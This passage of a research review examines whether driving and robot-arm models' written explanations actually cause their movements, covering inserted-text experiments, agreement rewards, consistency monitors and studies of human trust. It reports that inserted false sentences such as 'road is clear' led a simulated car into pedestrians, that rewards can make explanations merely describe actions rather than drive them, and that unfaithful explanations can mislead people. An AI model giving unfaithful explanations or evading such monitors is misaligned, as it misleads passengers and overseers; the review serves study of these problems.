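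corrected path = path after the model's own step − strength × slope of the penalty

The penalty rises if the path goes past a safe stopping point, and its slope shows how to change the path to reduce it. The stopping point is:

safe distance = distance to the obstacle's centre − half the obstacle's length − the car's front end − a margin

With exact measurements of the obstacle, the share of paths that ran into it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining failures occurred at 8 metres, where a car or lorry left no room to stop. In the 24 AlpaSim scenes, collisions fell from 13 to none. The weights hadn't changed, so the model could already produce braking paths. The correction was very cautious, though, and typically stopped the car 18 metres short.

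A real car wouldn't have exact measurements, so the researchers also trained small networks to estimate the obstacle's presence and distance from Alpamayo's hidden states. At six new CARLA sites, using these estimates reduced the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%, while exact measurements reduced it to 6.0%. The networks didn't transfer to AlpaSim's more realistic images. Even after retraining on those images, they had trouble distinguishing a stopped vehicle from one driving normally, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

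They also tried using Alpamayo's text as the trigger. On a separate set of scenes, an image-based detector caught 71% of hazards. Adding the text raised this to 87%, but also raised false alarms from 11% to 18%. With a better image detector, adding the text raised the share of hazards caught by only 0.9 percentage points and false alarms by 16.7 points. The text contained some useful information about danger, but a good detector could get nearly all of it from the images.

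The correction would improve coherence without making the text affect the driving. If a corrected car wrote "stop for the stationary car" and stopped, the sentence would name the real cause, because the correction depends on the stationary car. But the corrected car would have stopped even if the text had been about something else.

### Why the results for Alpamayo 1.5 differ

Nguyen and colleagues call the text's influence on Alpamayo 1.5 strong and Manalu and colleagues call it weak, but to some extent they are describing the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues judge the effect by its consistency. The average change was about 0.4 metres, yet it was easy to detect because it was about as large as the variation from one moment to the next. Manalu and colleagues also found a consistent effect, and call it weak because blanking the cameras had five to seven times as much effect.

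According to Cercola and colleagues, the cameras have only about a tenth as much influence on forward motion as the ego history does. The text's effect would therefore look even smaller if it were measured against the ego history.

The masking results from Wagner and colleagues also fit once we distinguish missing text from contrary text. They hid Alpamayo 1.5's text, and its planning didn't suffer. Manalu and colleagues found that deleting the text had barely more effect than paraphrasing it. Like DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm model, Alpamayo 1.5 can work without its text, but contrary text still changes its path.

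Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, made the strength of this pull adjustable. At each refinement step, they calculated how Alpamayo 1.5 would change the path with its text and without it, then combined the two:

step = step without text + w × (step with text − step without text)

With w at 0 the text has no influence, and with w at 1 the model behaves normally. In 300 scenes reconstructed from real drives, the car completed 243 without leaving the road or causing a collision when w was 0, 254 when it was 0.5, and 252 when it was 1. It caused 21, 10 and 13 collisions respectively. Each scene was run only once, so the differences in completed scenes could easily be chance, and the collision figures are only weak evidence that some influence from the text is better than none. In one scene, the text called for a lane change that the road didn't allow, and the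 unmodified model's path followed it. This supports the view that the text influences the path on familiar-looking images, and that the influence isn't always helpful. But Seo and Joa varied the strength of the model's own text and not its meaning, so their study doesn't show how closely the path follows what the text says.

Unfamiliar graphics probably explain some of the remaining difference, but not all of it. Alpamayo 1.5 did not always stop for the obstacles in Cercola and colleagues' CARLA scenes when its text called for stopping, so CARLA's images alone are not enough to make the path follow the text. Manalu and colleagues also found that the text's meaning affected the path on real footage. A rough calculation suggests that the effect was larger in CARLA. If the gentle braking in Nguyen and colleagues' test continued for 6.4 seconds, the two paths would be about 1.3 metres apart on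 average, twice the largest effect that Manalu and colleagues measured. But Nguyen and colleagues also inserted more extreme sentences and used an empty road, which could have contributed to the larger effect.

The contents of the road are a better-supported explanation, because within one simulator the same false "road is clear" sentence led the car into a kerbside pedestrian but not into a stopped car. Alpamayo's design allows this, since its action expert draws on all its inputs together at every layer and nothing fixes how much each contributes (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026). An obvious obstacle could therefore outweigh a sentence that would change the car's path on an empty street.

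One small experiment doesn't fit this account neatly. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory explanations of a single scene. Its path stayed the same for all of them, even when the researchers hid some of its other inputs, including the images. A dominant obstacle can't explain why the path didn't change when the images were hidden. The ego history might have been enough to determine the path, but a single scene can't show how often this happens.

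The evidence doesn't support the idea that the text controls Alpamayo's speed but not its steering, even though the clearest positive results concern braking and the worst coherence concerns left and right. Cercola and colleagues found that swapped text had very little effect on forward motion, where the effect should have been largest if the text controlled speed. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure steering in their insertion tests. The figure of 71 of 155 scenes measures how often the text and the path agreed, not how changing the text affects steering, and it may be low partly because of bends in the road.

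The type of edit could more simply explain that small effect on forward motion. Cercola and colleagues swapped texts between clips, and they don't report choosing replacements that implied a different action. Many driving texts amount to "keep your lane" or "keep your distance", so some of the swaps may have changed very little. Manalu and colleagues picked replacements with a different decision, and Nguyen and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a stop where there was nothing to stop for. The effect seems to have been larger the more a text contradicted the scene.

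To decide between these explanations, researchers could use the AlpaSim scenes in which the vehicle ahead either stops or drives on. In both versions, they would insert the sentence demanding a stop, the sentence stating that the road is clear, and a paraphrase of the model's own text. They would measure speed and steering separately, then repeat the same layouts in CARLA. If the text had much more influence in CARLA, the graphics would be responsible. If its influence fell in both simulators when the vehicle ahead stopped, the view of the road would matter more.

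The 13 scenes that ended in a collision would be especially informative. Researchers could first check whether Alpamayo's text called for a stop in time. Where it didn't, they could insert a sentence calling for one early and keep it there. If the car then stopped short of the vehicle, the original collision was at least partly due to the model's text. If the car still hit it, even a correct and timely reason to brake had too little influence on the path.

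## Ways to make the explanation and the action agree

When a robot's text and movement disagree, engineers can reject the movement, sound an alarm, or change the training so that disagreement becomes rarer. Researchers have tried all three, and some report large gains in agreement. But agreement can rise either because the movement has started to follow the text or because the text has become a better description of a movement that the network computes from the camera image anyway. Only the first change makes the stated reason a cause of the movement.

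### Picking the movement that fits the plan

*Do What You Say* presents SEAL, which leaves the robot's network as it is and filters its movements. The network is a version of π0 that writes a plan, a list of what it has done so far and the next step, such as picking up a can of soup. After each new piece of text, SEAL works like this:

1. The network generates ten candidate movements, which differ because chance plays a part in generating them.
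2. A simulator plays out each candidate until the network would next stop to write.
3. GPT-4o receives the plan, an image from the start of the task and an image of the predicted result, and judges whether the result fulfils the plan.
4. The robot carries out the first candidate that GPT-4o accepts.

The researchers built SEAL because their robot was better at planning actions than carrying them out. On ten simulated tasks that it had seen in training, its written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the arm's movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. With SEAL, the robot succeeded in 94% to 97% of attempts on these tasks, depending on how much training data the network had. On new combinations of familiar tasks, it did up to 15% better than earlier methods. When the background and camera viewpoint changed, its success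 rate fell to 45%, still more than 17 points above the next best method.

SEAL partly avoids the problem of bypass paths because GPT-4o uses the plan to filter candidate movements, so the plan can affect the action even if the network didn't use it to generate them. If someone changed "soup" to "butter" in the plan, GPT-4o should reject movements that fetch the soup. But the plan has this effect only when the candidates lead to different results. If all ten pick up the soup, the filter changes nothing, and the network may have chosen the soup from the image rather than the plan.

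The filter also can't help if the network never proposes a good movement, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudges fine contact between gripper and object. SEAL had another advantage in the experiments, since it predicted results with copies of the simulator in which the robot was working. A physical robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and either would make mistakes.

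### Rewarding agreement

Training can instead make agreement more likely. NVIDIA's agreement reward for Alpamayo, described earlier, uses seven basic speed actions and seven basic steering actions. One decision in the explanation can correspond to several of these actions. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, a left lane change may consist of steering left, steering briefly right to straighten up, and going straight.

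This reward is the same whether the path changes to fit the text or the text changes to fit the path. Suppose the model writes "stop" but plans a path that keeps moving. Training can make stopping paths more likely after the word "stop", or it can make the word less likely in scenes where the planned path keeps moving. The second change makes the text and the path agree without giving the text any influence over the path.

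NVIDIA trains the model to write its path as 128 tokens in the same sequence as the text, partly because this makes rewards easier to apply. When the model drives, the separate action expert generates the path instead, so any agreement between text and path learned with the tokens has to carry over to a different network.

Foutter and colleagues examined how reinforcement learning changed Alpamayo's text. For 200 samples, an annotator compared the text from before and after this training, and judged whether the two differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded whether the path was closer to the human driver's before or after training. The path often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the text also improved, but the researchers call the link inconclusive.

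### Pinocchio's five checks

A reward like NVIDIA's compares the path with the stated action and ignores whether the rest of the explanation hangs together. Foutter and colleagues' critic, Pinocchio, checks more of it. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, then plans a path. Pinocchio judges five pairs:

- whether the description fits the image
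- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the path does what the justification implies

Without the last check, a path that speeds up could fit the manoeuvre "speed adaptation" even if the justification called for slowing down.

If R is 1 for a consistent pair and 0 for an inconsistent one, the consistency of the whole explanation is the product:

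trace consistency = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

If the judge finds any pair of stages inconsistent, the product is 0. Foutter and colleagues use this formula to prove that full mediation implies consistency. Under full mediation, the model computes each stage only from the one before it, so everything in the path must have come through the manoeuvre, everything in the manoeuvre through the justification, and so on back to the image. A perfect judge would therefore find every pair consistent, and the product would always be 1.

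A consistent trace isn't necessarily faithful, because the action may still be computed through a path that bypasses the trace. In the paper's words, trace consistency "filters out unfaithful traces but does not certify the underlying computation".

The proof also assumes that each stage interprets the previous stage's words by their ordinary meaning. If the word "stop" always made a model accelerate, its text would control the path completely but still fail the check. ORION's speed changed when researchers repeated the word "depicts", which suggests that such arbitrary links occur. A failed check may therefore result from a strange use of words instead of a bypass path, though the explanation would mislead a reader in both cases.

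No perfect judge exists, so the researchers trained one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the pairs in 40,000 examples, and a smaller model learned from its labels. On a sample of 100 explanations, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. The smaller model, Pinocchio, reached an accuracy of 87% against labels it hadn't seen, after equal weighting of consistent and inconsistent cases. It outputs a probability c that each pair is consistent. Leaving out a part for correct layout, the reward for the driving model is:

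reward = −(average distance from the human driver's path) + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this is a softer version of the product formula. The penalty for a pair is zero when Pinocchio assigns a probability of 1 that it is consistent, about 0.7 when the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

The researchers trained the driving model on American scenes and tested it on about 20,000 German ones.

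| Reward during training | Distance from the human's path | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Judge that compares the text with a reference | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between the last row and the two rows above it. But the path was about 4% further from the human driver's than with the reward for accuracy alone.

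The second row is a reason to interpret these gains cautiously. Rewarding an accurate path, with no reward for agreement, raised consistency by almost 16 points. A network that gets better at perceiving the road may well describe it better and drive on it better, without either improvement causing the other. Gemini also both labelled the examples Pinocchio learned from and judged the final results, so the driving model may partly have learned to write what Gemini accepts.

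Foutter and colleagues also tried a reward that comes closer to testing causal influence by swapping in reasoning saved from other attempts. Only 43.9% of explanations from the model trained this way passed all five checks, about the same as with the reward for accuracy alone. Getting the text to influence the action seems to be a separate goal from making it consistent.

The third headline figure, 1.6 times, comes from 66 German scenes to which Gemini had added a hazard, such as a fire on the road, a wrong-way vehicle or a falling cyclist. The model trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both text and path in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. The Pinocchio model responded to the hazard in its text in 12 scenes and in its path in 21. If the two were unrelated, they would be expected to coincide in about four scenes, so five is little evidence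 that the text guided the path. The researchers treat the results as a sign of the direction of the effect, since none of the models had seen AI-generated images in training.

### An arm that follows its own numbers

CoRAct, a method for robot arms, avoids one weakness of these rewards by keeping the text fixed. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) first train a network to write how far the hand should move and turn, what the gripper should do, and where in the image the gripper should end up. They then freeze this network and train a small component to choose the random starting point from which the action network builds a movement.

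For each recorded scene, the action network generates eight candidate movements. Each candidate gets one reward for matching the movement described in the text and another if a predicted image of the result shows the gripper in the described position. The text is held fixed, so agreement can rise only if the movements change. The gripper's movement matched the text in 91.8% of cases, up from 69.8%, and the average error in position fell from 0.40 to 0.17 centimetres. Success on two sets of simulated tasks rose by 4.3 and 2.0 points.

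As a robot's movements improve, they could match the text more often even if the text doesn't guide them. The more informative experiment is therefore the one in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, corrected the text while the arm was working. The table shows success on two tasks.

| Version | Inserting a flower | Handling a chemistry tube |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24% | 22% |
| Agreement training | 26% | 30% |
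| Corrected text | 52% | 40% |
| Both | 66% | 52% |

Corrections raised success by 28 and 18 points without the agreement training, and by 40 and 22 points with it. The arm therefore responded to its text even without the training, which seems to have made it respond more, though this evidence comes from only two tasks. The second row shows why better agreement may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues explain that once an attempt goes wrong, the arm's own text becomes unreliable, so the arm can't recover by following it closely.

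Like the movement descriptions that helped ERVLA, these numbers don't include the reason the hand is moving. Subgoals and longer plans would be closer to reasons, but the researchers leave them for future work.

### Binding the path to a decision

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a stated decision can control a path. The work started from MindDrive, a driving model that states one of seven speed decisions, each linked to its own candidate path. The choice hardly mattered, because all seven paths amounted to the same action in 86% of the moments examined. MindDrive's stated decision contradicted its planned path 83.5% of the time.

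Zhang and colleagues give a short proof of how imitation allows this. Recorded driving contains one path for each scene, and therefore one correct decision. Take any planner P that uses the decision, and define another planner P′ that ignores whatever decision it receives:

P′(scene, any decision) = P(scene, the expert's decision in that scene)

P′ can infer the expert's decision from the scene, so it matches P on every training example and has the same training error. Imitation alone therefore does not favor P, the planner that uses the explanation. The same argument applies to a robot arm whenever the scene and instruction determine its training text.

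Commit2Drive removes this shortcut by giving one scene several correct answers:

1. A fixed rule reads a recorded path as one of four decisions. A final speed below 0.5 metres per second means "stop", a change of more than 1 metre per second means "slow down" or "accelerate", and anything else means "keep speed".
2. For each of the other decisions, software creates a path along the same route with a different speed. It discards paths that would hit something or break a traffic rule.
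3. The planner learns to produce each remaining path when it receives the matching decision and a target, such as a final speed or a stopping distance.
4. When the car drives, a language model chooses the decision and the target, and the planner produces the path.

Every version of a scene has the same image, so only the decision determines which path the planner should produce. On ten simulated routes, the stated decision contradicted the planned path in 1.8% of moments, compared with 80.1% for MindDrive on the same routes.

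That result shows only that the decision and the path agree, so the researchers also forced the decision to each possible value in recorded scenes. The path followed the forced decision at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. When they left the alternative paths out of training, the path followed every forced decision in only 32.4% of scenes. The planner still receives image information through its own hidden states, which could bypass the decision, but this information almost never overrode it. The researchers describe the constraint as "learned and not guaranteed", unlike the fixed motion model that Wagner and colleagues used to execute stated actions.

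So "the car planned to slow down because it had decided to slow down" is a faithful but limited explanation here. The decision covers only speed, and the experiment doesn't show why the language model made it. The model receives a list of facts from the car's vision system, such as a stationary car 12 metres ahead, and any of them might have led to the decision.

The reason for a decision is clearer when the decision comes from a fixed rule. The researchers added one rule for red lights and another for imminent collisions, and the planner carried out 7,372 of the 7,375 decisions based on these rules. In those cases, an engineer can say exactly why the car decided to stop, because someone wrote the rule. Driving scores on the ten routes fell slightly, from 53.09 to 51.57.

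A car's words can match its plan even when its later motion does not, so a passenger would notice much less of the improvement. Over the next 2.5 seconds, the car's actual motion differed from the stated decision 52.4% of the time, because the car makes a new plan at every step and may change its decision. The words of SimLingo, another driving model, contradicted its plan in 59.6% of moments on these routes, but its actual motion differed from its words in only 19.4%.

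### What wrong text costs

When a robot's movement follows its text, mistakes in the text carry over into the movement. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' false sentence "road is clear" led Alpamayo 1.5 to drive into simulated pedestrians. The Commit2Drive experiments give a rough estimate of the harm from such mistakes, and the table shows how often a planned path would have led to a collision within three seconds.

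| Training | Given the correct decision | Given the model's own decision |
|---|---|---|
| With alternative paths | 0.50% | 1.31% |
| Without them | 1.08% | 1.16% |

The planner that follows its decisions closely was much safer when the decisions were correct, and slightly more dangerous when they came from the language model. The planner that often ignores them did about equally well with both. The small gap in the last column could be chance, because the researchers trained the looser planner only once. The language model's decisions also came from an earlier version of the model, and the "correct" decisions came mostly from the expert's future motion, which a car wouldn't have while driving.

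Making a model's path follow its stated decision more closely helps when the decision is better than the path. MindDrive's stated decision matched the expert's 33% of the time and its path did so 71% of the time, so making the path follow the decision would have made the path worse. In Wagner and colleagues' tests, most models' stated actions were better than their paths, so making the paths follow them would have helped.

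Developers can limit the damage from a wrong sentence by restricting what the text may say. Commit2Drive, for example, rules out keeping speed or accelerating when its vision system reports a red light for the car's lane. Developers can also add a safeguard that responds to the obstacle and doesn't depend on the sentence, so it protects the car when the sentence is wrong. Cercola and colleagues' braking correction works this way.

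### Using disagreement as an alarm

Agreement between a robot's explanation and its action can be useful for safety even though it doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. If a car's text calls for a stop but its planned path continues, at least one of them is probably wrong, and knowing this before the car moves is useful.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested the idea on 150 pairs of text and path that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in AlpaSim. People first judged each text without looking at the path. They accepted 100 texts as true to the scene, safe to follow and logical. Of the 50 they rejected, 43 made claims that the images didn't support. They accepted 61 of the 75 texts about staying in the lane, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

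Of the 100 acceptable texts, 26 were paired with a path that did not match the text. Seven of those 26 paths (27%) were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%). This difference could arise even if the text did not cause the path.

The researchers then tried to detect the 26 mismatches automatically. The simplest monitor uses fixed rules, reconstructed from the description of NVIDIA's consistency reward. The others ask an AI model to compare the text with the car's planned positions and speeds, and some also give it the car's position relative to the lane. F1, in the last column, combines the share of mismatches found with the share of alarms that were correct, and has a maximum of 1.

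| Monitor | Mismatches found, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no lane data | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane data | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Jev 1.14, with lane data | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

Lane data helped because, on a bend, a car's path alone doesn't show which way the car moved within its lane. In one scene, the text described a nudge to the left, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The lane curved right, and the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it, which matched the text.

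The poor result for the fixed rules is a problem for NVIDIA's reward, since a reward can't correct mismatches it doesn't detect. But Yu and colleagues warn that their reconstruction may differ from the original. If NVIDIA used a similar reward on Alpamayo 1.5, training may also have removed the mismatches that such rules catch, leaving mostly the ones they miss.

None of these monitors is ready to be a car's only safeguard. The best one flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. The two unsafe paths it missed matched their text, as did five of 15 unsafe paths in a separate set from hazardous scenes. A perfect consistency monitor would miss all of these. People also had to remove the unreliable texts before the test, and one person did most of the labelling.

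Speed is also a problem, because Alpamayo makes ten plans a second. With lane data, the AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds to judge one plan. Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of writing an answer, took about a tenth of a second but raised many more false alarms. With a small judge, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%. The researchers checked recorded plans, so they don't know whether a car that acted on the alarms would drive more safely.

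An alarm of this kind works best when the text and the path are partly independent, which they would not be if the explanation were faithful. If a false "road is clear" completely controlled the path, the two would match and the alarm would not go off. Rewarding agreement could also weaken the alarm by teaching the model to describe a dangerous path accurately instead of planning a safer one. Developers could check for this by running the 150-pair test before and after such training and counting unsafe paths as well as mismatches.

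## What listeners come to believe

A passenger can judge a car's explanation only by its words and the view from the window, while a monitor can compare it with the car's planned path. An unfaithful explanation causes harm through what people do after hearing it, such as keeping their hands off the wheel or stepping into the road.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what a robot can do. *Overtrust* means relying on a robot for something it can't do safely, and *undertrust* means refusing to rely on it for something it does well. Suppose a delivery robot brakes reliably for people in daylight but not at dusk. Someone who steps in front of it at dusk overtrusts it, and the same person may undertrust it at noon by waiting for it to pass. Because people can make both mistakes with the same robot, *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends calibrating trust for particular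 functions as well as for the robot as a whole.

In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) want people's trust in a robot to be justified, which requires the robot to give them enough information to understand its behaviour. They warn that a language model's explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a robot, or watch whether they rely on it, when they intervene, and how well they predict its next action. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* advises combining a questionnaire with a measure of behaviour, since the two can give different results, as measures of preference and prediction did in Zhang and colleagues' study of decision-tree explanations. Prediction also differs from trust, because someone who understands a robot well enough to predict correctly that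 it will drop a glass shouldn't trust it with one.

### Which explanations earn trust

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that opened medicine bottles with safety caps. It chose each action by combining a planner and a haptic model. The planner had learned the usual order of steps, such as push, twist and pull, from 64 human demonstrations. The haptic model predicted the next step from the forces on the gripper.

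The researchers divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched a robot make one successful and one failed attempt to open a bottle, and four of the groups also saw an explanation. All participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot to do the task. Finally, they watched a new attempt without an explanation and predicted the robot's next action from eight options. The table compares each of the four explanation groups with the group that saw only the video.

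| Explanation | Reported trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's steps, shown live | Higher | Higher |
| Forces on the gripper, shown live | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Both | Higher | Higher |
| Written summary at the end | No clear difference | Higher |

The forces mattered a great deal to the robot's performance. Across five bottles, the planner and the haptic model did about equally well alone and better together. On the bottle with the hardest lock, which the robot had to pinch at particular points, the haptic model did better than the planner. Yet showing people the forces didn't raise their trust. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the components that raise trust need not be the ones that contribute most to performance.

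Both live displays showed information that the robot used, so the experiment compared two true but partial explanations. People trusted the one they could follow more. A company that chose explanations by their trust ratings would show customers the planner and leave out the forces, even for a bottle that the robot could open only by sensing them.

The written summary improved people's predictions but did not raise their reported trust. It listed the key actions, such as pushing and twisting the cap three times, and appeared only after the robot had finished. A robot that gives fluent reasons while it moves might affect people differently.

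Explanations also failed to raise trust in a study of language models that plan for robots. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, showed 30 people plans for a simulated robot that carries balls between rooms. One planner was a conventional search program that was always right. The others used GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of the GPT-4o plans to be wrong. After people learned whether the plans were right, they rated their trust in the search program at 6.27 out of 7 and in the basic GPT-4o planner at 3.85. Adding explanations to the GPT-4o planner did not significantly change trust.

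People judged more plans correctly with explanations, an average of 1.76 out of 2 instead of 1.52. But the explanations included whether the plan was right, and people judged it afterwards, so the gain doesn't show that the reasons helped. With the basic planner, people had to judge the plan before being told. The researchers also wrote the explanations, and a typical one described which ball the plan had failed to move, not why GPT-4o had proposed the plan. The study is decent evidence that people care more about correctness than about commentary on it, but it didn't test a planner's account of its own reasons.

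### When people follow the robot

People can rely heavily on a robot that has explained nothing. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people through a building, and it guided half of them badly. Minutes later, when the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, all 26 chose to follow the same robot.

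The emergency seems to have mattered. Computerworld (2016) reported that when the researchers removed it in other experiments, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Some participants may also have assumed that a university wouldn't let them come to harm. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on questionnaires completed in calm conditions. A person may learn that a robot is unreliable, report this accurately, and still follow it in an emergency.

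A blind person led by a robotic guide dog is in a similar position, because they can't check most of what it announces. Young, Lian and colleagues tested a four-legged robot that led people along a corridor by a rigid handle (*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, 2026). A conventional planner chose the route. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't steer but produced spoken comments of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right." It based these on a list of objects that a camera had detected and, in two of the three versions, the planned route.

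Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other 10 wore eye masks. Trust was highest, at 3.81 out of 5, when the robot described both obstacles and route every three seconds. It was 3.49 for a version that spoke every two seconds and used more camera frames, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Satisfaction with the explanations correlated almost perfectly with trust (0.949), and Young and colleagues suggest that better explanations are therefore critical for increasing trust. They may be right, but the same people answered both sets of questions after the same walk, so anyone who enjoyed the walk might have given high marks for everything. The study did not measure behaviour, such as how readily people followed the robot or whether they slowed down.

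The two visually impaired participants both trusted the robot partly because it sounded definite, and one remarked that "it wasn't guessing". But the definite tone came from a language model limited to eight words, which left little room to express doubt. The robot sometimes announced turns that weren't there. Its object detector also missed walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them.

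The comments can also mislead more subtly, by implying a cause. "Chair on left, moving right" combines an object from the camera with a turn from the planner. The language model's input doesn't show whether the planner turned because of the chair or because the route to the goal went that way. Participants reported more trust when the robot made the movement it had announced, but that only tests whether the announcement matched the movement.

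### Mistakes that people can see

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a car's explanation is plainly wrong. They showed 232 people simulated drives with three versions of the explanations, spoken by a synthetic voice and displayed on the dashboard. If the car braked for a pedestrian, the correct version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version replaced the pedestrian with a cyclist, and the third also gave the wrong action, such as "Merging right". The driving was the same in all three versions and always good.

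| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car | Confidence in its driving | Satisfaction with explanation | Would rely on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.59 | 5.16 | 6.38 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | 3.48 | 3.68 | 3.13 | 24% |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.71 | 2.84 | 2.20 | 16% |

The first three columns are ratings out of 10. The last column is the share of answers in which people would rather rely on the car than take control. This choice was hypothetical.

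Wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the car's driving even though the driving hadn't changed, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. Confidence fell a further 0.45 points if the wrongly announced action would have caused an accident.

Whether these listeners were unreasonable depends on how the car is built. If its speech and steering use the same perception system, a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have a perception problem, but if a separate narrator produces the words, the mistake is not evidence about the driving. The listeners could not tell which kind of car they were watching, and they seem to have assumed that one system did both the talking and the driving.

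Viewers could see every error in this experiment through the windscreen. The wrong reasons were ungrounded, and the wrong actions were both ungrounded and incoherent. The experiment included no explanations that were unfaithful in ways viewers couldn't detect.

The results suggest that if developers tune explanations to passengers' ratings, they will remove mistakes that passengers can see but keep explanations that misstate why the car acted. When a car mistakes a cardboard cut-out for a person, brakes, and reports a person, its explanation is faithful, but passengers can see that it is wrong and will probably trust the car less. If it instead brakes for a puddle and says it braked for a nearby pedestrian, it doesn't lose their trust, because the explanation seems right to them.

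### Mistakes that people can't see

The best evidence on hidden mistakes comes from software, not robots. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and decided which to accept. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

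| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers. According to the paper's abstract, reasoning text also makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, but in the figures it raised acceptance of right answers only. People who saw arguments both for and against an answer did best, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between the one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance.

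Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. DeepSeek R1 had answered the problems, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards. People therefore felt they understood R1 best when they read another model's argument for its answer, which is roughly what a narrator running alongside a robot's controller provides.

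Two other studies come closer to varying faithfulness itself. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people who ranked several responses against one another trusted a language model less when its explanations were false. According to Palod and colleagues' account of that study, people who saw the responses one at a time rated unfaithful explanations as highly as genuine ones. A robot normally gives one explanation for one action, so its listeners also judge explanations one at a time.

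*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared genuine explanations of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, with random ones. Neither kind ever raised reported trust. When the classifier was moderately accurate, random explanations significantly lowered trust, while genuine ones did not. This is mildly encouraging, but random explanations probably also look odd, and people may have noticed only that. Noticing oddness wouldn't help them with an unfaithful explanation that made sense.

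### The missing robot experiment

No robot study seems to have varied whether an explanation is true of the controller while keeping its fluency constant, although one may exist outside the preprint literature. Human-robot interaction researchers mostly measure other things. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies, which measured, among other things, task time, success rate, and how likeable, intelligent, safe and easy to use people found the robot. The review names overtrust as a challenge, but none of its categories of measurement covers whether an explanation is true of the robot's controller.

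*Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) finds a similar gap in work on robots that model what people believe. Some of this work is presented as explainable AI, but none of it is assessed by that field's criteria.

For this experiment, the researchers must know what drives the controller's actions, as in Zaman and Srivastava's tests on language models. They could build two simulated delivery robots, one that brakes for people and one that brakes for crossing stripes. Both robots would stop in the same way when a pedestrian is on a striped crossing. Half of each robot's viewers would hear that it stopped because of the pedestrian, and the other half that it stopped because of the stripes. All the viewers would then see a pedestrian step onto a road without stripes.

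| Robot brakes for | Stated reason | A believer expects it to | It actually |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Pedestrian | Brake | Brakes |
| People | Stripes | Carry on | Brakes |
| Stripes | Pedestrian | Brake | Carries on |
| Stripes | Stripes | Carry on | Carries on |

The second row leads viewers to trust the robot too little, so those with a stop button would press it needlessly. The third leads them to trust it too much, so they would press it too late or not at all. Another group would hear no explanation, to test whether a false one is worse than none.

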